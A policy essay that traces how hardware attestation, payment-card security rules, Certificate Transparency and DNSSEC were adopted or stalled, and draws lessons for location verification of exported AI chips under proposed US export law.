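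Microsoft could require more, because it wrote the operating system and certified the hardware. Since 28 July 2016, manufacturers have had to include version 2.0 of the TPM in every new model of Windows PC and ship it switched on, according to Microsoft's *TPM recommendations*. The rule also accepted a TPM that runs in a protected part of the main processor instead of on a separate chip. TechRadar's *Microsoft has a clever plan to secure Windows 10 devices* reported that TPMs were still uncommon in consumer machines at the time. Windows also began to set up the TPM automatically, which spared users the restarts and warning screens.

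The Windows 11 requirement went further because it affected people who had bought their computers years earlier. Microsoft's *Windows 11 enables security by design from the chip to the cloud* (2021) announced that all certified systems would have TPM 2.0. The chip was chiefly meant to protect keys and passwords through BitLocker and Windows Hello, which logs users in with a face, fingerprint or PIN. Owners whose PCs did not qualify could stay on Windows 10, but Microsoft ended free security fixes for it on 14 October 2025. In TechRepublic's *Windows 11*, Microsoft's David Weston described the aim as "turning on the security tech we have". Even so, a September notice from Microsoft (2026) introduced a recommendation to flag eligible company PCs whose TPM was still disabled.

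Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs) are a great success by number installed, but their market has hardly grown beyond the machines for which Microsoft sets the rules. ABI Research's *Stagnant Demand for Trusted Platform Modules in the PC Client Market* (2024) found that PCs and printers remained the main uses and forecast 199 million shipments in 2028, about the same as before the pandemic. The Trusted Computing Group designed TPM 2.0 partly for industrial equipment and other connected devices, but rival chips suited the manufacturers of those devices better.

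### Why remote attestation lagged

With BitLocker, the chip checks only that the computer's register values are the same as when it sealed the key, so nobody has to know what the values mean. Before a planned firmware update, Windows can suspend the check and afterwards seal the key to the new values. A remote verifier who receives an unfamiliar value, however, has to work out whether it comes from an update or an attack.

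Measurements that change between releases or are poorly documented make it hard to verify what software a computer has started. *TPMSpy* (Lacko and Švenda, 2026) examined systemd, the software that starts up most major versions of Linux. The researchers recorded 1,000 starts of each release from 2020 to 2025 and compared the measurements with the documentation. The developers had added one measurement in 2016 but did not document it until 2021, and a later release moved it from register 8 to register 12. When the researchers turned on measurement of the disk's encryption key, the entry went into a separate file, so a verifier who knew only the standard log could not account for the register's value. They also tested Windows 11, but its documentation was too vague for a similar comparison.

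Ordinary updates cause false alarms too. *PRA-TLS* (2026), a paper on attesting applications, cites experiments with Keylime, an open-source attestation system, in which unexpected operating system updates made healthy machines fail the check. An administrator who has to investigate false alarms after every update will be tempted to ignore the results. The same experiments also revealed five ways for an attacker to escape detection.

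A list of reference values would help, but in 2024 the NSA found that few vendors published one. A company with ten laptop models and five firmware releases for each would need fifty trusted values for the firmware alone. If vendors don't supply them, the company's administrators must collect them and decide which to trust. The TCG has a standard format for such lists, but vendors have little reason to produce them for customers who don't check reports.

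Privacy protections add another step. Each TPM has a unique built-in key, but the design doesn't allow that key to sign reports, because it could then serve as a permanent serial number. The chips don't ship with a separate identity key for signing, so an organisation has to create one on each machine and keep track of which key belongs to which computer.

A verifier who solved all these problems would still need the power to grant or refuse something, as the Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) points out. In 2024 the NSA knew of no finished product that combined device identities, signed reports and reference values to decide which machines could join a network. The agency's own open-source tool could alert owners to changes but not decide which machines to admit.

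Microsoft offers companies a simpler check. An employer can deny a PC access to sensitive files in the cloud unless the PC's attestation report satisfies a policy, for example that Secure Boot is on. Secure Boot blocks startup software that lacks an approved signature. A few yes-or-no settings are much easier to judge than a complete list of hashes, just as an encryption routine was easier to certify than a whole operating system. The employer also owns the computers, so it can install what it likes without persuading anyone to accept the check.

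Video games are a harder case, because the player owns the PC and may want to deceive the verifier. Anderson had mentioned preventing cheating at games as a possible use in 2003. In 2025 Activision began to require PC players of its new Call of Duty game to have a TPM, and to check their machines through Microsoft's attestation service. Activision shuts out players who refuse, which is the kind of power that worried Schoen.

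Cloud operators also use attestation to check their own servers. A false alarm is expensive for them because it can lead them to idle or scrap working hardware worth millions of dollars. The TCG concludes that attestation reports must become reliable enough to justify scrapping a machine that fails. That cost gives operators a strong reason to get faulty measurements fixed, whereas a manufacturer could ship a faulty measurement in a hundred million TPMs that nobody uses and never receive a complaint.

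Local uses eventually helped remote ones. Activision could demand a TPM because Microsoft had spent years making sure players had one, and the extra hardware cost was close to nothing. But this came more than twenty years after the first chips shipped, and unlocking disks had done little to produce reference values, stable measurements or verifiers. In the earlier model, *n* therefore has to be counted separately for each use. Half a billion PCs with a TPM made the next disk-encryption product cheaper to offer but were of very little use to somebody who needed to check a stranger's computer.

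### Intel SGX and the missing consumer market

An outsider did insist on evidence in the case of Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which Intel introduced in its consumer processors in 2015. A program can ask the processor to set aside an enclave, a region of memory that even the operating system cannot read. The processor encrypts the enclave's data before writing it to main memory. It also hashes the enclave's code while loading it and can sign that hash for an outsider. Because the hash covers one small program rather than everything the computer has loaded since it was switched on, the program's publisher can calculate the correct value in advance.

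Film studios wanted this kind of protection for Ultra HD Blu-ray, the disc format for 4K films. Their licensing rules called for hardware protection on PCs, and CyberLink's PowerDVD, which added support for the discs in 2017, relied on SGX to keep the decryption keys from the computer's owner. This was close to Anderson's Disney example. But viewers also needed a suitable disc drive, motherboard and display, even though a cheap player connected to a television could show the same films. The studios cared about the evidence, but viewers had to buy the equipment and got only permission to watch in return.

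Intel left SGX out of its 11th-generation Core processors in 2021 and out of later consumer chips. PowerDVD could no longer play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs on new PCs, and CyberLink advised customers to keep their older processors. Security flaws probably contributed to Intel's decision. In 2018, for example, researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to extract the keys that SGX uses to sign its reports. An attacker with those keys could forge reports until Intel replaced the keys. But the flaws also affected servers, where Intel kept SGX. Intel seems to have dropped it from consumer chips mainly because few consumer programs used it.

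Server customers had more use for SGX. Intel's 2021 Xeon processors raised the maximum enclave memory from a few hundred megabytes to 512 gigabytes per processor, enough for a large database. TDX, Intel's newer technology for protecting whole virtual machines, still uses an SGX enclave to sign its reports.

The messaging service Signal uses SGX to find out which of a user's contacts are also on Signal. Before sending the contacts' numbers to an enclave on a server, the app checks that the hash in the enclave's signed report matches the one it expects. If it doesn't match, the app doesn't send the numbers. The check protects users' privacy, so they have good reason to want it, and Signal pays for the servers because it wants to offer that privacy. With Ultra HD Blu-ray, by contrast, the viewer had to pay for a check that protected the studio.

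## Card networks and web browsers that required proof

Shops that take payment cards are in a similar position to the Blu-ray viewer. If thieves copy card numbers from a shop's computers, banks and cardholders bear much of the loss, so the shop gains little from better security. But most shops depend on card payments, and the card networks used this to demand proof of security. Websites depend on browser makers in the same way, because a site that the main browsers block loses nearly all its visitors.

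### Security audits for shops

In 2004, the card networks introduced the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which covers every business that handles card data. For example, merchants must encrypt card numbers they send over public networks and may not keep a card's security code after a payment.

How a merchant proves compliance depends on its size. eWeek describes four levels, from Level 1, for merchants with more than 6 million Visa transactions a year, to Level 4, which includes nearly all small shops. A Level 1 merchant needs a full on-site assessment every year. Under Mastercard's rules, the smallest merchants assess themselves once a year and have an approved company scan their networks for weaknesses every quarter.

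Visa deals with merchants through their banks, so it penalised the banks and left them to press merchants to comply. It set deadlines of 30 September 2007 for the largest merchants and 31 December for mid-size ones. The trade news site insideARM reported that Visa then fined banks $25,000 a month for each large merchant that had missed the deadline and $5,000 for each mid-size one. IAPP (2007), an association of privacy professionals, noted that Visa had also set aside $20 million to reward banks whose merchants complied. Card companies could also withdraw a merchant's right to take cards, a penalty that could close many businesses.

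Fees probably mattered more than fines to the largest merchants. A fine of $25,000 a month comes to $300,000 a year. Visa also reserved its best interchange rates, which determine what a merchant pays on each sale, for merchants that proved compliance by the September deadline. eWeek reported that these rates could be worth $10 million to $20 million a year to the largest merchants, at least thirty times a year's fines.

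Compliance among Level 1 merchants rose from 12 per cent in March 2006, according to SC Media, to 40 per cent in July 2007. *PCI Compliance Among Retailers Growing* (Schuman, 2008) reported that it reached 65 per cent by late October and 77 per cent by the end of 2007. The jump around the deadline suggests that the financial incentives worked, although large projects tend to finish near their deadlines anyway.

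Visa's *U.S. PCI DSS Compliance Status* (2015) and earlier figures in Digital Transactions, a payments magazine, show how much the results depended on size.

| Merchant level | Merchants in 2015 | Share of Visa transactions | Compliant, end of 2007 | Compliant, 2008–09 | Compliant, June 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 476 | 50% | 77% | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 1,088 | 13% | 62% | 93% | 93% |
| 3 (online sales) | 3,586 | under 5% | – | 57% | 67% |
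| 4 | about 5 million | 32% | – | – | "moderate" |

Visa did not require proof from Level 4 merchants across its network, because it could hardly collect data from so many. An unnamed executive told Digital Transactions that the share with validated compliance was probably in single digits. Some payment companies did better when they ran their own programmes. American Banker's *No Dramatic Change In Merchant PCI Compliance* reports that Sterling Payment Technologies enrolled 68 per cent of its merchants within four months and got more than two-thirds of those to comply, or nearly half of all its merchants. But Visa could cover 63 per cent of its transactions by checking fewer than 1,600 companies, so it had little reason to press the other five million as hard.

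The card networks' pressure made audits routine among large merchants but could not make them reliable, partly because an audit shows only what the assessor found at the time. The retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013, and about two months later thieves began stealing some 40 million card numbers from its tills.

### A liability shift for chip cards

A magnetic stripe holds the same data at every purchase, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip produces a new code for each purchase, much as a nonce shows that an attestation report is new. Chip cards had spread in Europe years earlier, but US shops had little reason to buy new terminals because the bank that issued the original card normally bore the loss from a counterfeit.

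On 1 October 2015 the card networks introduced a liability shift, a rule that moves the cost of a loss to the party that did not adopt a safeguard. Visa's *EMV Liability Shift* (EMV is the chip standard) describes the main case. If someone used a counterfeit copy of a chip card at a terminal that could read only stripes, Visa generally charged the merchant's bank, which could pass the loss on to the merchant. The bank that issued the card still paid if it had not put a chip on the card, or if both sides had adopted chips and a counterfeit got through anyway.

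The liability shift let each shop decide whether to upgrade. Suppose a new terminal costs $500 and lasts five years. It is worth buying if the shop would otherwise lose more than $100 a year to counterfeit cards, so a shop that expects to lose $300 a year should upgrade and one that expects to lose $50 should not. But as other shops upgrade, thieves take their copied cards to the remaining stripe terminals. Once the second shop expects to lose more than $100 a year, it should upgrade too. Each upgrade raises the expected losses of the shops that haven't upgraded, so a liability shift can keep adoption going without further pressure.

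Visa had announced the change in 2011 and told the firms that process payments to be ready for chip data by April 2013. Most merchants still missed their deadline. Some bought terminals but had to wait for certification before they could turn them on, and a group of merchants sued the card networks over the fraud bills they received in the meantime. In July 2016 Visa temporarily stopped banks from charging merchants for counterfeit purchases under $25.

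Adoption then rose every year, according to figures from Visa (2016), Electronic Payments International for 2017, Visa (2018) and Visa (2019). The first percentage in the table is an estimate based on Visa's later totals.

| Date | US locations accepting chip cards | Share of storefronts |
|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | 392,000 | about 8% |
| October 2016 | 1.7 million | 37% |
| 2017 | 2.3 million | 55% |
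| December 2018 | 3.1 million | 68% |
| June 2019 | 3.7 million | 80% |

Between September 2015 and March 2019, counterfeit losses fell by 87 per cent at merchants who had upgraded and by 62 per cent across all merchants, according to Visa, which wanted merchants to upgrade. The gap suggests that much of the remaining fraud had moved to stripe terminals. *Chip Cards Reduce Fraud for Some Retailers*, an article from NACS, the convenience stores' trade association, reported early signs of this. In late 2015 fraud fell sharply at five retailers that had adopted chips and rose by 11.4 per cent at five that had not, though ten retailers are a very small sample. Fuel pumps also remained exposed for longer. Because they are expensive to replace, Visa gave their US owners until October 2020 to upgrade, and later extended the deadline to April 2021.

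Fraud also moved online, where buyers type in the card number and the chip's code isn't used. The Federal Reserve estimates that in-person card fraud in the US fell from about $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion, so total card fraud increased. Chips did not cause all of the rise in remote fraud, because online shopping was growing anyway, but the country gained far less than the fall in counterfeiting implies.

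### Public logs of web certificates

A browser accepts a website's certificate if a certificate authority on the browser's list issued it. Any authority on the list can issue a certificate for any site, so one careless or dishonest authority endangers every site. In 2011 attackers used a fraudulent certificate for Google's domains to target internet users in Iran.

Google responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs in which anyone can see which certificates an authority has issued. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a draft to several logs. Each log returns a signed receipt, which is a promise to publish the entry, and the authority puts the receipts in the final certificate. The browser already holds the logs' public keys, so it can check the receipts without contacting anyone. Chrome initially required between two and five receipts, including one from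 a Google log and one from another operator's log. An attacker would therefore have to corrupt at least two log operators to hide a false certificate.

A log operator must also be unable to remove an entry undetected. The log hashes each certificate, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash represents the whole log. The operator signs and publishes that hash. If the operator later deletes a certificate, it can no longer show that the new log extends the old one, and anyone who kept the old hash can prove the change. These measures let a domain's owner find a false certificate and have it revoked, but they don't stop an authority from issuing one.

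Certificate authorities had reasons to stay out of the logs, including privacy, security and the protection of business information, according to *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem* (Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues, 2018). The researchers also created bait domains and found that strangers began to probe them within minutes of the certificates appearing in the logs. When the standard first appeared in 2013, Google and GoDaddy were almost the only companies with certificates in the logs.

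Google started with a small penalty. Websites could buy an extended-validation certificate, for which the authority checked the company's legal identity, and Chrome then displayed the company's name beside the web address. Google's *Certificate Transparency* explains that from 1 January 2015, sites whose certificates lacked the receipts lost this display but otherwise worked as before. Google had announced the rule in September 2013, but Stark, Sleevi and colleagues found in *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?* that most authorities waited until the last month before the deadline to add receipts.

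In 2015 Symantec, one of the largest certificate authorities, admitted that it had issued 23 test certificates without the domain owners' knowledge. Sleevi (2015) reported in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* that Google found several more in the logs with a few minutes' work. Symantec then found another 164 certificates for 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. Google required Symantec to log all new certificates from 1 June 2016, and Chrome rejected those without receipts. Another batch of questionable certificates was discovered in January 2017. Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set out how Chrome would stop trusting Symantec's existing certificates in two stages during 2018. Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert.

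In October 2016 Google extended the rule to everyone, announcing that all new certificates would need receipts within a year. It later gave the authorities six more months in *Certificate Transparency in Chrome*. Scheitle and colleagues found that logging remained fairly low until the new deadline approached, then jumped from March 2018. Five authorities issued 99 per cent of the certificates in April. In *Certificate Transparency Enforcement in Google Chrome*, O'Brien (2018) told the authorities that visitors would see a full-page warning on any site with a non-compliant certificate issued after 30 April. Companies could turn the check off on devices they managed, for instance to keep the names of internal sites secret.

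By early September 2018 the rule applied to 42.6 per cent of Chrome's encrypted connections, and 99.5 per cent of those complied. Stark and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, also reported less flattering results. Users clicked past about half of the new warnings, compared with 28 per cent of certificate warnings in general. Some switched to another browser, which is a risk for any browser maker that adopts a strict rule before its rivals do. Apple began enforcing a similar rule in Safari later that year, and Firefox followed in 2025. *How to Measure TLS, X.509 Certificates, and Web PKI* (2024) puts the combined market share of Chrome and Safari at over 90 per cent.

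Chrome's threat was only one cause of compliance. In early 2018, Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for other companies, accounted for 42 per cent of the compliant sites among the 10,000 most visited, and it logged its certificates even where no browser required it. But Symantec's customers made up another 27 per cent and sites with extended validation 13 per cent, with some overlap, and Chrome had put pressure on both groups.

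Website owners did not have to do anything, which helped. Stark and colleagues contrast this with public key pinning, an earlier defence that required each site to tell browsers which keys to accept. Site owners found pinning hard to set up correctly, few used it, and Chrome dropped it.

Researchers soon began searching the logs for phishing sites too, and attackers began searching them for new targets. But *SoK* (2023), a survey of systems that use public logs, notes that browser makers are still the only ones who can punish a bad certificate authority.

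### Why DNSSEC did not spread

DNSSEC, the standard for signing the internet's address directory, had government backing and an earlier start. The owner of a domain signs its address records, and the operator of the domain above it vouches for the owner's key. For nasa.gov, the operator of .gov vouches for NASA's key, and the operator of the directory's root vouches for .gov's key. Resolvers, the servers that look up addresses for users, check these signatures. They usually belong to the users' internet providers.

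In August 2008 the White House budget office ordered federal agencies to adopt DNSSEC, a system for digitally signing domain name records. *Securing the Federal Government's Domain Name System Infrastructure* (Evans, 2008) set deadlines of January 2009 for signing .gov and December 2009 for signing the agencies' own domains. Agencies had to submit plans and report their progress every year, but the memo named no penalty for being late. NIST (2009) hoped that contractors, trading partners and online shops would also adopt DNSSEC.

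Many agencies did not follow the order. Route Fifty's *DNSSEC spreads slowly through government domains* (2010) reported that only 36 per cent of 1,185 federal domains passed a check nine months after the deadline. Its *Agencies way behind in using DNSSEC to secure .gov domains* (2012) reported that, of 359 agencies surveyed, 57 per cent had signed their domains and only 45 per cent had also linked their keys to .gov so that others could verify the signatures.

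Outside government, APNIC's *Measuring the use of DNSSEC* (2023) gives signing rates of 4.3 per cent for .com and 5.3 per cent for .net. APNIC manages internet addresses for the Asia-Pacific region. Its *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) puts the 2025 signing rate for domains worldwide at 7 per cent. It also gives a validation rate of 36 per cent, but CircleID explains that this figure mostly reflects which resolver an internet provider has chosen, not whether domain owners sign. TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026) uses Cloudflare data to estimate that 9.9 per cent of queries went to signed domains and that only 0.57 per cent were validated end to end.

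One explanation for DNSSEC's slow adoption is that it is hard to use. Owners have to manage keys, replace them from time to time and pass each change to the domain above. APNIC thinks automation would help a great deal, and several European country domains with high signing rates already offer it. Domains such as .com, which alone has 159 million names, need approval to offer it from ICANN, which coordinates domain names. But APNIC also says that adoption has continued to rise only slowly even though the tools have greatly improved, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation. Certificate Transparency was hard to implement too, but a handful of certificate authorities could do the work for everyone.

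The weak mandate is another possible explanation. A penalty would probably have made agencies sign sooner, but .gov had at most about 5,000 domains in 2012. Even if every agency had complied, the worldwide rate would have changed very little unless other domain owners had their own reasons to sign.

Domain owners had few such reasons to sign, because nobody refuses to connect to an unsigned domain. Signing also brings a risk that owners of unsigned domains don't face, since a mistake can cut the domain off from every user whose resolver checks signatures. In 2010, twenty federal domains had signatures that failed the check. Resolver operators are cautious too, and APNIC (2025) found that some internet providers were turning validation off. Since March 2026, DigiCert has refused to issue a certificate if it finds DNSSEC errors, a rule that Realtime Register announced to its customers in advance.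 This rule also penalises owners who make mistakes with DNSSEC, but not those who never adopt it.

Web certificates further reduce the benefit of DNSSEC because they already give most website owners a defence that browsers enforce. If an attacker sends a user to a false address for a bank, the browser will normally reject the fake site because the site lacks the bank's certificate. DNSSEC still protects email and other services, and makes it harder to trick a certificate authority into issuing a false certificate.

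A browser maker that required DNSSEC would have cut its users off from most of the web, because more than 90 per cent of domains were unsigned. Google avoided this problem with Certificate Transparency by applying the rule only to new certificates. The old ones expired within a little over three years. Domain owners can keep their records unsigned for as long as they like, so a browser maker would have to phase in a DNSSEC requirement some other way.

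I think the main reason for the difference is that browsers don't refuse unsigned names, but the number of people who had to act mattered almost as much. There is some support for the second point in the Netherlands, where the registry gave the companies that sell .nl names a discount for each signed one. Most .nl names are now signed, although no browser requires it.

### Who could refuse service in AI computing

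No company has this much power over all AI computing, but Nvidia comes closest. It designs most of the chips that AI developers want, and it has begun to attach reporting conditions when it supplies cloud companies. Large cloud companies have similar power over the developers who rent from them. Insurers have less power, because a data centre can still run if they refuse to cover it.

Nvidia could do much of the work for its customers by building attestation into every new chip, just as certificate authorities put receipts into every new certificate. A supplier could also phase in its requirement, as Google did. It might first offer earlier delivery to buyers who provide evidence, then require evidence from buyers who have broken the rules, and later from everyone. Old chips would be a longer-lasting problem than old certificates, because chips don't expire and their owners may run them for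 many years.

Nvidia also has much less control over a chip after selling it. A card network approves each payment and a browser checks a certificate at each new connection, so either can refuse at any time. Nvidia can withhold updates, support and future sales, which matters to a cloud company that plans to expand but not much to a smuggler who already has the chips. A cloud company can cut off a customer immediately, but the customer may find a neocloud (a newer company whose main business is renting out AI chips) that asks fewer questions. Card fraud moved in much the same way, first to terminals that read magnetic stripes and then online.

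Nvidia's motive also differs from Visa's and Google's. Visa's banks lost money to counterfeiters, and false certificates endangered Google's users, but Nvidia gets paid for a chip even if the buyer later smuggles it to a forbidden country. A government could change this by making the seller liable, but only if someone can detect the loss. A cardholder notices a strange purchase, and the bank can trace it to a particular terminal. Smuggling a chip creates no such charge to notice, so the government would need location evidence before it could hold anyone responsible.

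Buyers also have more choice than websites do, because a developer who dislikes Nvidia's terms can buy from AMD or rent Google's chips, while a website can't choose its visitors' browsers. Buyers outside the United States may have another reason to look elsewhere, since they can rely on Nvidia's evidence only if they trust Nvidia. Google required a receipt from a log that it did not run, and no independent party yet fills that role for AI chips.

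## Checking where exported AI chips are

An export regulator is a natural first user of location evidence because it can already punish illegal sales but mostly lacks the information to do so. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can examine the paperwork before a sale and refuse a licence. After the sale, it has no reliable way to know where the chips end up, as Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, explained in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. It also can't send inspectors everywhere, because its resources are extremely constrained, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

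### Evidence of smuggling

Nvidia, the main seller of AI chips, now accepts that smuggling happens. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules and that the diversion happened further down the supply chain, among its "customers' customers' customer".

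The scale of smuggling is much less certain. AI Frontiers cites press investigations of two large deals. In one, a market vendor arranged a shipment worth over $100 million in Shenzhen, China. In the other, smugglers moved more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million to Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* puts the proceeds of smuggled chip sales at $2.5 billion. At the Russian deal's price of about $37,500 a chip, that would buy about 67,000 chips. But these are only the discovered cases, and nobody knows what share of the total they represent.

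Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought billions of dollars' worth of its chips, show how hard it can be for even the seller to check where its chips are. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), the chips arrived inside computers that often stayed in their boxes for weeks or months, and Megaspeed blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect them. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testified that Megaspeed eventually seemed unwilling to let Nvidia check every box, and Nvidia's top lawyer then put the company on a no-sale list. Nvidia says it has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is still investigating.

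Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) relays a Reuters report that US officials hid tracking devices in AI chip shipments they considered likely to be diverted. The government evidently has a use for location evidence, but a hidden tracker helps only with shipments that officials already suspect, and it tracks the package rather than the chip itself.

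### How a ping limits the distance

Ping-based location verification relies on landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known locations, and on a secret key that the chipmaker places in each chip. Suppose a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, has declared a chip. A landmark server in Singapore sends the chip a nonce, and the chip signs it with its secret key and replies immediately. The server times the round trip and checks the signature to confirm that the reply came from a holder of that chip's key. It then converts the time into a maximum distance and checks whether the declared location is within that distance.

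The conversion takes one line. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres a millisecond. The signal has to go out and come back, so a round trip of *t* milliseconds means that the distance *d* satisfies

*d* ≤ 200*t* / 2 = 100*t* kilometres.

If the reply to a server in Singapore takes 12 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,200 kilometres from the server. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometres away, so the chip is not in China. It could be in Johor, but it could also be in Jakarta or Ho Chi Minh City.

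A careful regulator would allow for radio links, which carry signals at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. The limit then becomes 150*t* kilometres, or 1,800 kilometres for the same reply, and this still excludes Hainan.

The method works because delay can make a chip look farther away but never nearer. Network equipment, winding cables and the time the chip needs to sign all lengthen the round trip, and a dishonest operator can lengthen it further by holding the reply back. But nobody can make the signal travel faster than light, and the chip cannot prepare its reply before it receives the nonce. A reply from Hainan would take about 20 milliseconds even through perfectly straight fibre, so a smuggler who needs to show 12 could not do so by buying better equipment.

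Network congestion can prevent an honest operator from proving where its chip is. If congestion delays the Johor chip's reply to 25 milliseconds, the chip's maximum possible distance from the server rises to 2,500 kilometres, which no longer excludes China. Because congestion varies from minute to minute, the server can repeat the check many times and use the fastest reply.

Using more servers narrows the area where the chip could be. If a server in Jakarta gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip must also be within 1,000 kilometres of Jakarta, which rules out Ho Chi Minh City. The verifier has to treat each reply time as an upper limit on the distance, not an estimate of it, because an operator who can add delay could distort an estimate.

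*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compares this approach with GPS, which is far more precise but easier to fake. Export rules mostly depend on which country a chip is in, so the paper concludes that this approach is precise enough.

### What a ping can miss

A valid signature identifies a key, but it identifies a particular chip only while the key stays inside that chip. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an adversary with physical access could extract the key, which would undermine the check. They propose recognising each GPU by small physical variations in its hardware instead. Their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

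A chip that is switched off or disconnected cannot respond to a location check. The computers that sat in boxes for months at Megaspeed's data centres would not have responded, whether or not anyone meant to smuggle them. Some legitimate data centres also keep their machines off the internet for security. A failure to respond therefore becomes strong evidence of smuggling only once nearly all legal chips respond regularly.

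The landmark servers also have to be close enough to the chips. If the nearest one is 1,500 kilometres away, even a reply with no delay shows only that the chip is somewhere in a circle 3,000 kilometres across. AI Frontiers reports that fewer than 500 landmarks would be enough, which is not many for a worldwide network. But some places would be hard to check however many servers there were. Hanoi is little more than 100 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply in roughly one millisecond to rule out China. That leaves the chip hardly any time to sign the reply, so an inspector would probably have to visit.

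The check also doesn't reveal who is using the chip. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Tech Policy Press, May 2025) gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that might be running ordinary cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, opened the December hearing by citing reports of Chinese developers remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Remote access becomes more attractive as location checks get better at preventing smuggling.

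### The CSET study

In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, published *Tracking AI Chips*. The paper compares ping-based verification and physical inspection with other ways of checking where a device is, including inventory management tools, video inspections and mail-in inspections. It assesses each method on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability.

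They found pings and physical inspections the most feasible, and recommended a central ping system with inspectors to follow up its leads. Video does worse because a camera can show a room full of genuine servers without showing which country the room is in. A physical visit establishes the location, but only for the day of the visit.

CSET expects pings to be more cost-effective than inspections and to scale better as the number of chips grows, because most of a ping network's cost is fixed, while inspectors have to be paid for every trip. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a network of timing servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. If one inspection cost $25,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, inspecting fifty foreign sites twice a year would cost $2.5 million, the same as the cheapest network. Inspecting a thousand sites twice a year would cost $50 million, and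 chips could still be moved between visits.

CSET calls the total cost "feasible but non-trivial". The 2024 IAPS paper was less cautious, estimating that a pure-software system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Later figures from Avellar and Grunewald, also published by IAPS, range from about $13 million to $63 million over five years, including the firmware. The early estimate now looks too low, perhaps because it assumed a simpler system. Yet even the highest figure is about a fifth of the value of the single smuggling deal with Russia. Spread over 100,000 exported chips, the most expensive network would cost $125 per chip per year, or a third of one per cent of the $37,500 that each chip sold for in that deal.

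The main doubts are therefore about how well location verification would work, rather than its price. CSET thinks it would help enforcement by producing leads and raising smugglers' costs, but also finds significant shortcomings that limit its net value, and says these have received too little attention. It leaves policymakers to judge whether to adopt location verification at all. BIS is thinly staffed, and the leads are useful only if someone has time to pursue them.

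If policymakers go ahead, CSET advises them to let each responsible company choose its own method at first, so that industry can develop and test several. After a trial period, BIS could require whichever worked best or leave the choice open. A good argument for this order is that an agency that picks a method too early may get one that does not work. But the security ratings of the 1980s show the risk of leaving the choice open for long. Google's gradual approach to web certificates worked partly because the company announced firm dates.

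CSET also wants one body to know where each chip should be, even after several resales, and to report any that are elsewhere. BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties could do this. Without such a body, a third owner might not know about a duty the first owner accepted, and the record would fail at the point where Huang says chips go missing.

CSET thinks a third party certified by BIS should own the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Otherwise, Nvidia would be checking the customers whose orders it depends on. The third party could serve the same role as the independent logs that Google required for web certificates. But certification does not determine who pays the third party. Under the Common Criteria, vendors chose and paid the laboratories that evaluated their products, so a laboratory that was too strict could lose business.

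### The Chip Security Act

The main attempt to create this demand by law is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says that the bill would have required "chip security mechanisms" in high-performance AI chips before export. Exporters would also have had to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. In June, Representative Bill Huizenga offered a similar text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Legislators often attach other measures to this bill because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) gives the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, a series of deadlines. The dates in the last column assume that the text becomes law unchanged on 31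 December 2026.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on methods and costs | 210 days | 29 July 2027 |
| Proposed rules | 270 days | 27 September 2027 |
| Final rule, with a mechanism required for exported chips | 1 year | 31 December 2027 |
| First review of possible stronger mechanisms | 2 years | 31 December 2028 |
| Stronger mechanisms, if the department wants them | 2 more years | 31 December 2030 |

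The rules would cover chips for data centres, not gaming chips, and would not apply inside the United States. The system would therefore not initially cover chips that a smuggler bought from an American dealer and took abroad without declaring them. The department could keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. It could also require companies to report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden countries. Violations would carry the same penalties as other breaches of export law.

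The text is fairly strict about exceptions compared with the old computer security policies. Agencies could excuse themselves from the C2 rule with a written explanation. The Commerce Secretary could waive this text's requirements only after consulting three other departments and finding, among other things, that the requirements unduly burden American competitiveness. The Secretary would also have to send Congress a detailed quantitative justification 30 days in advance.

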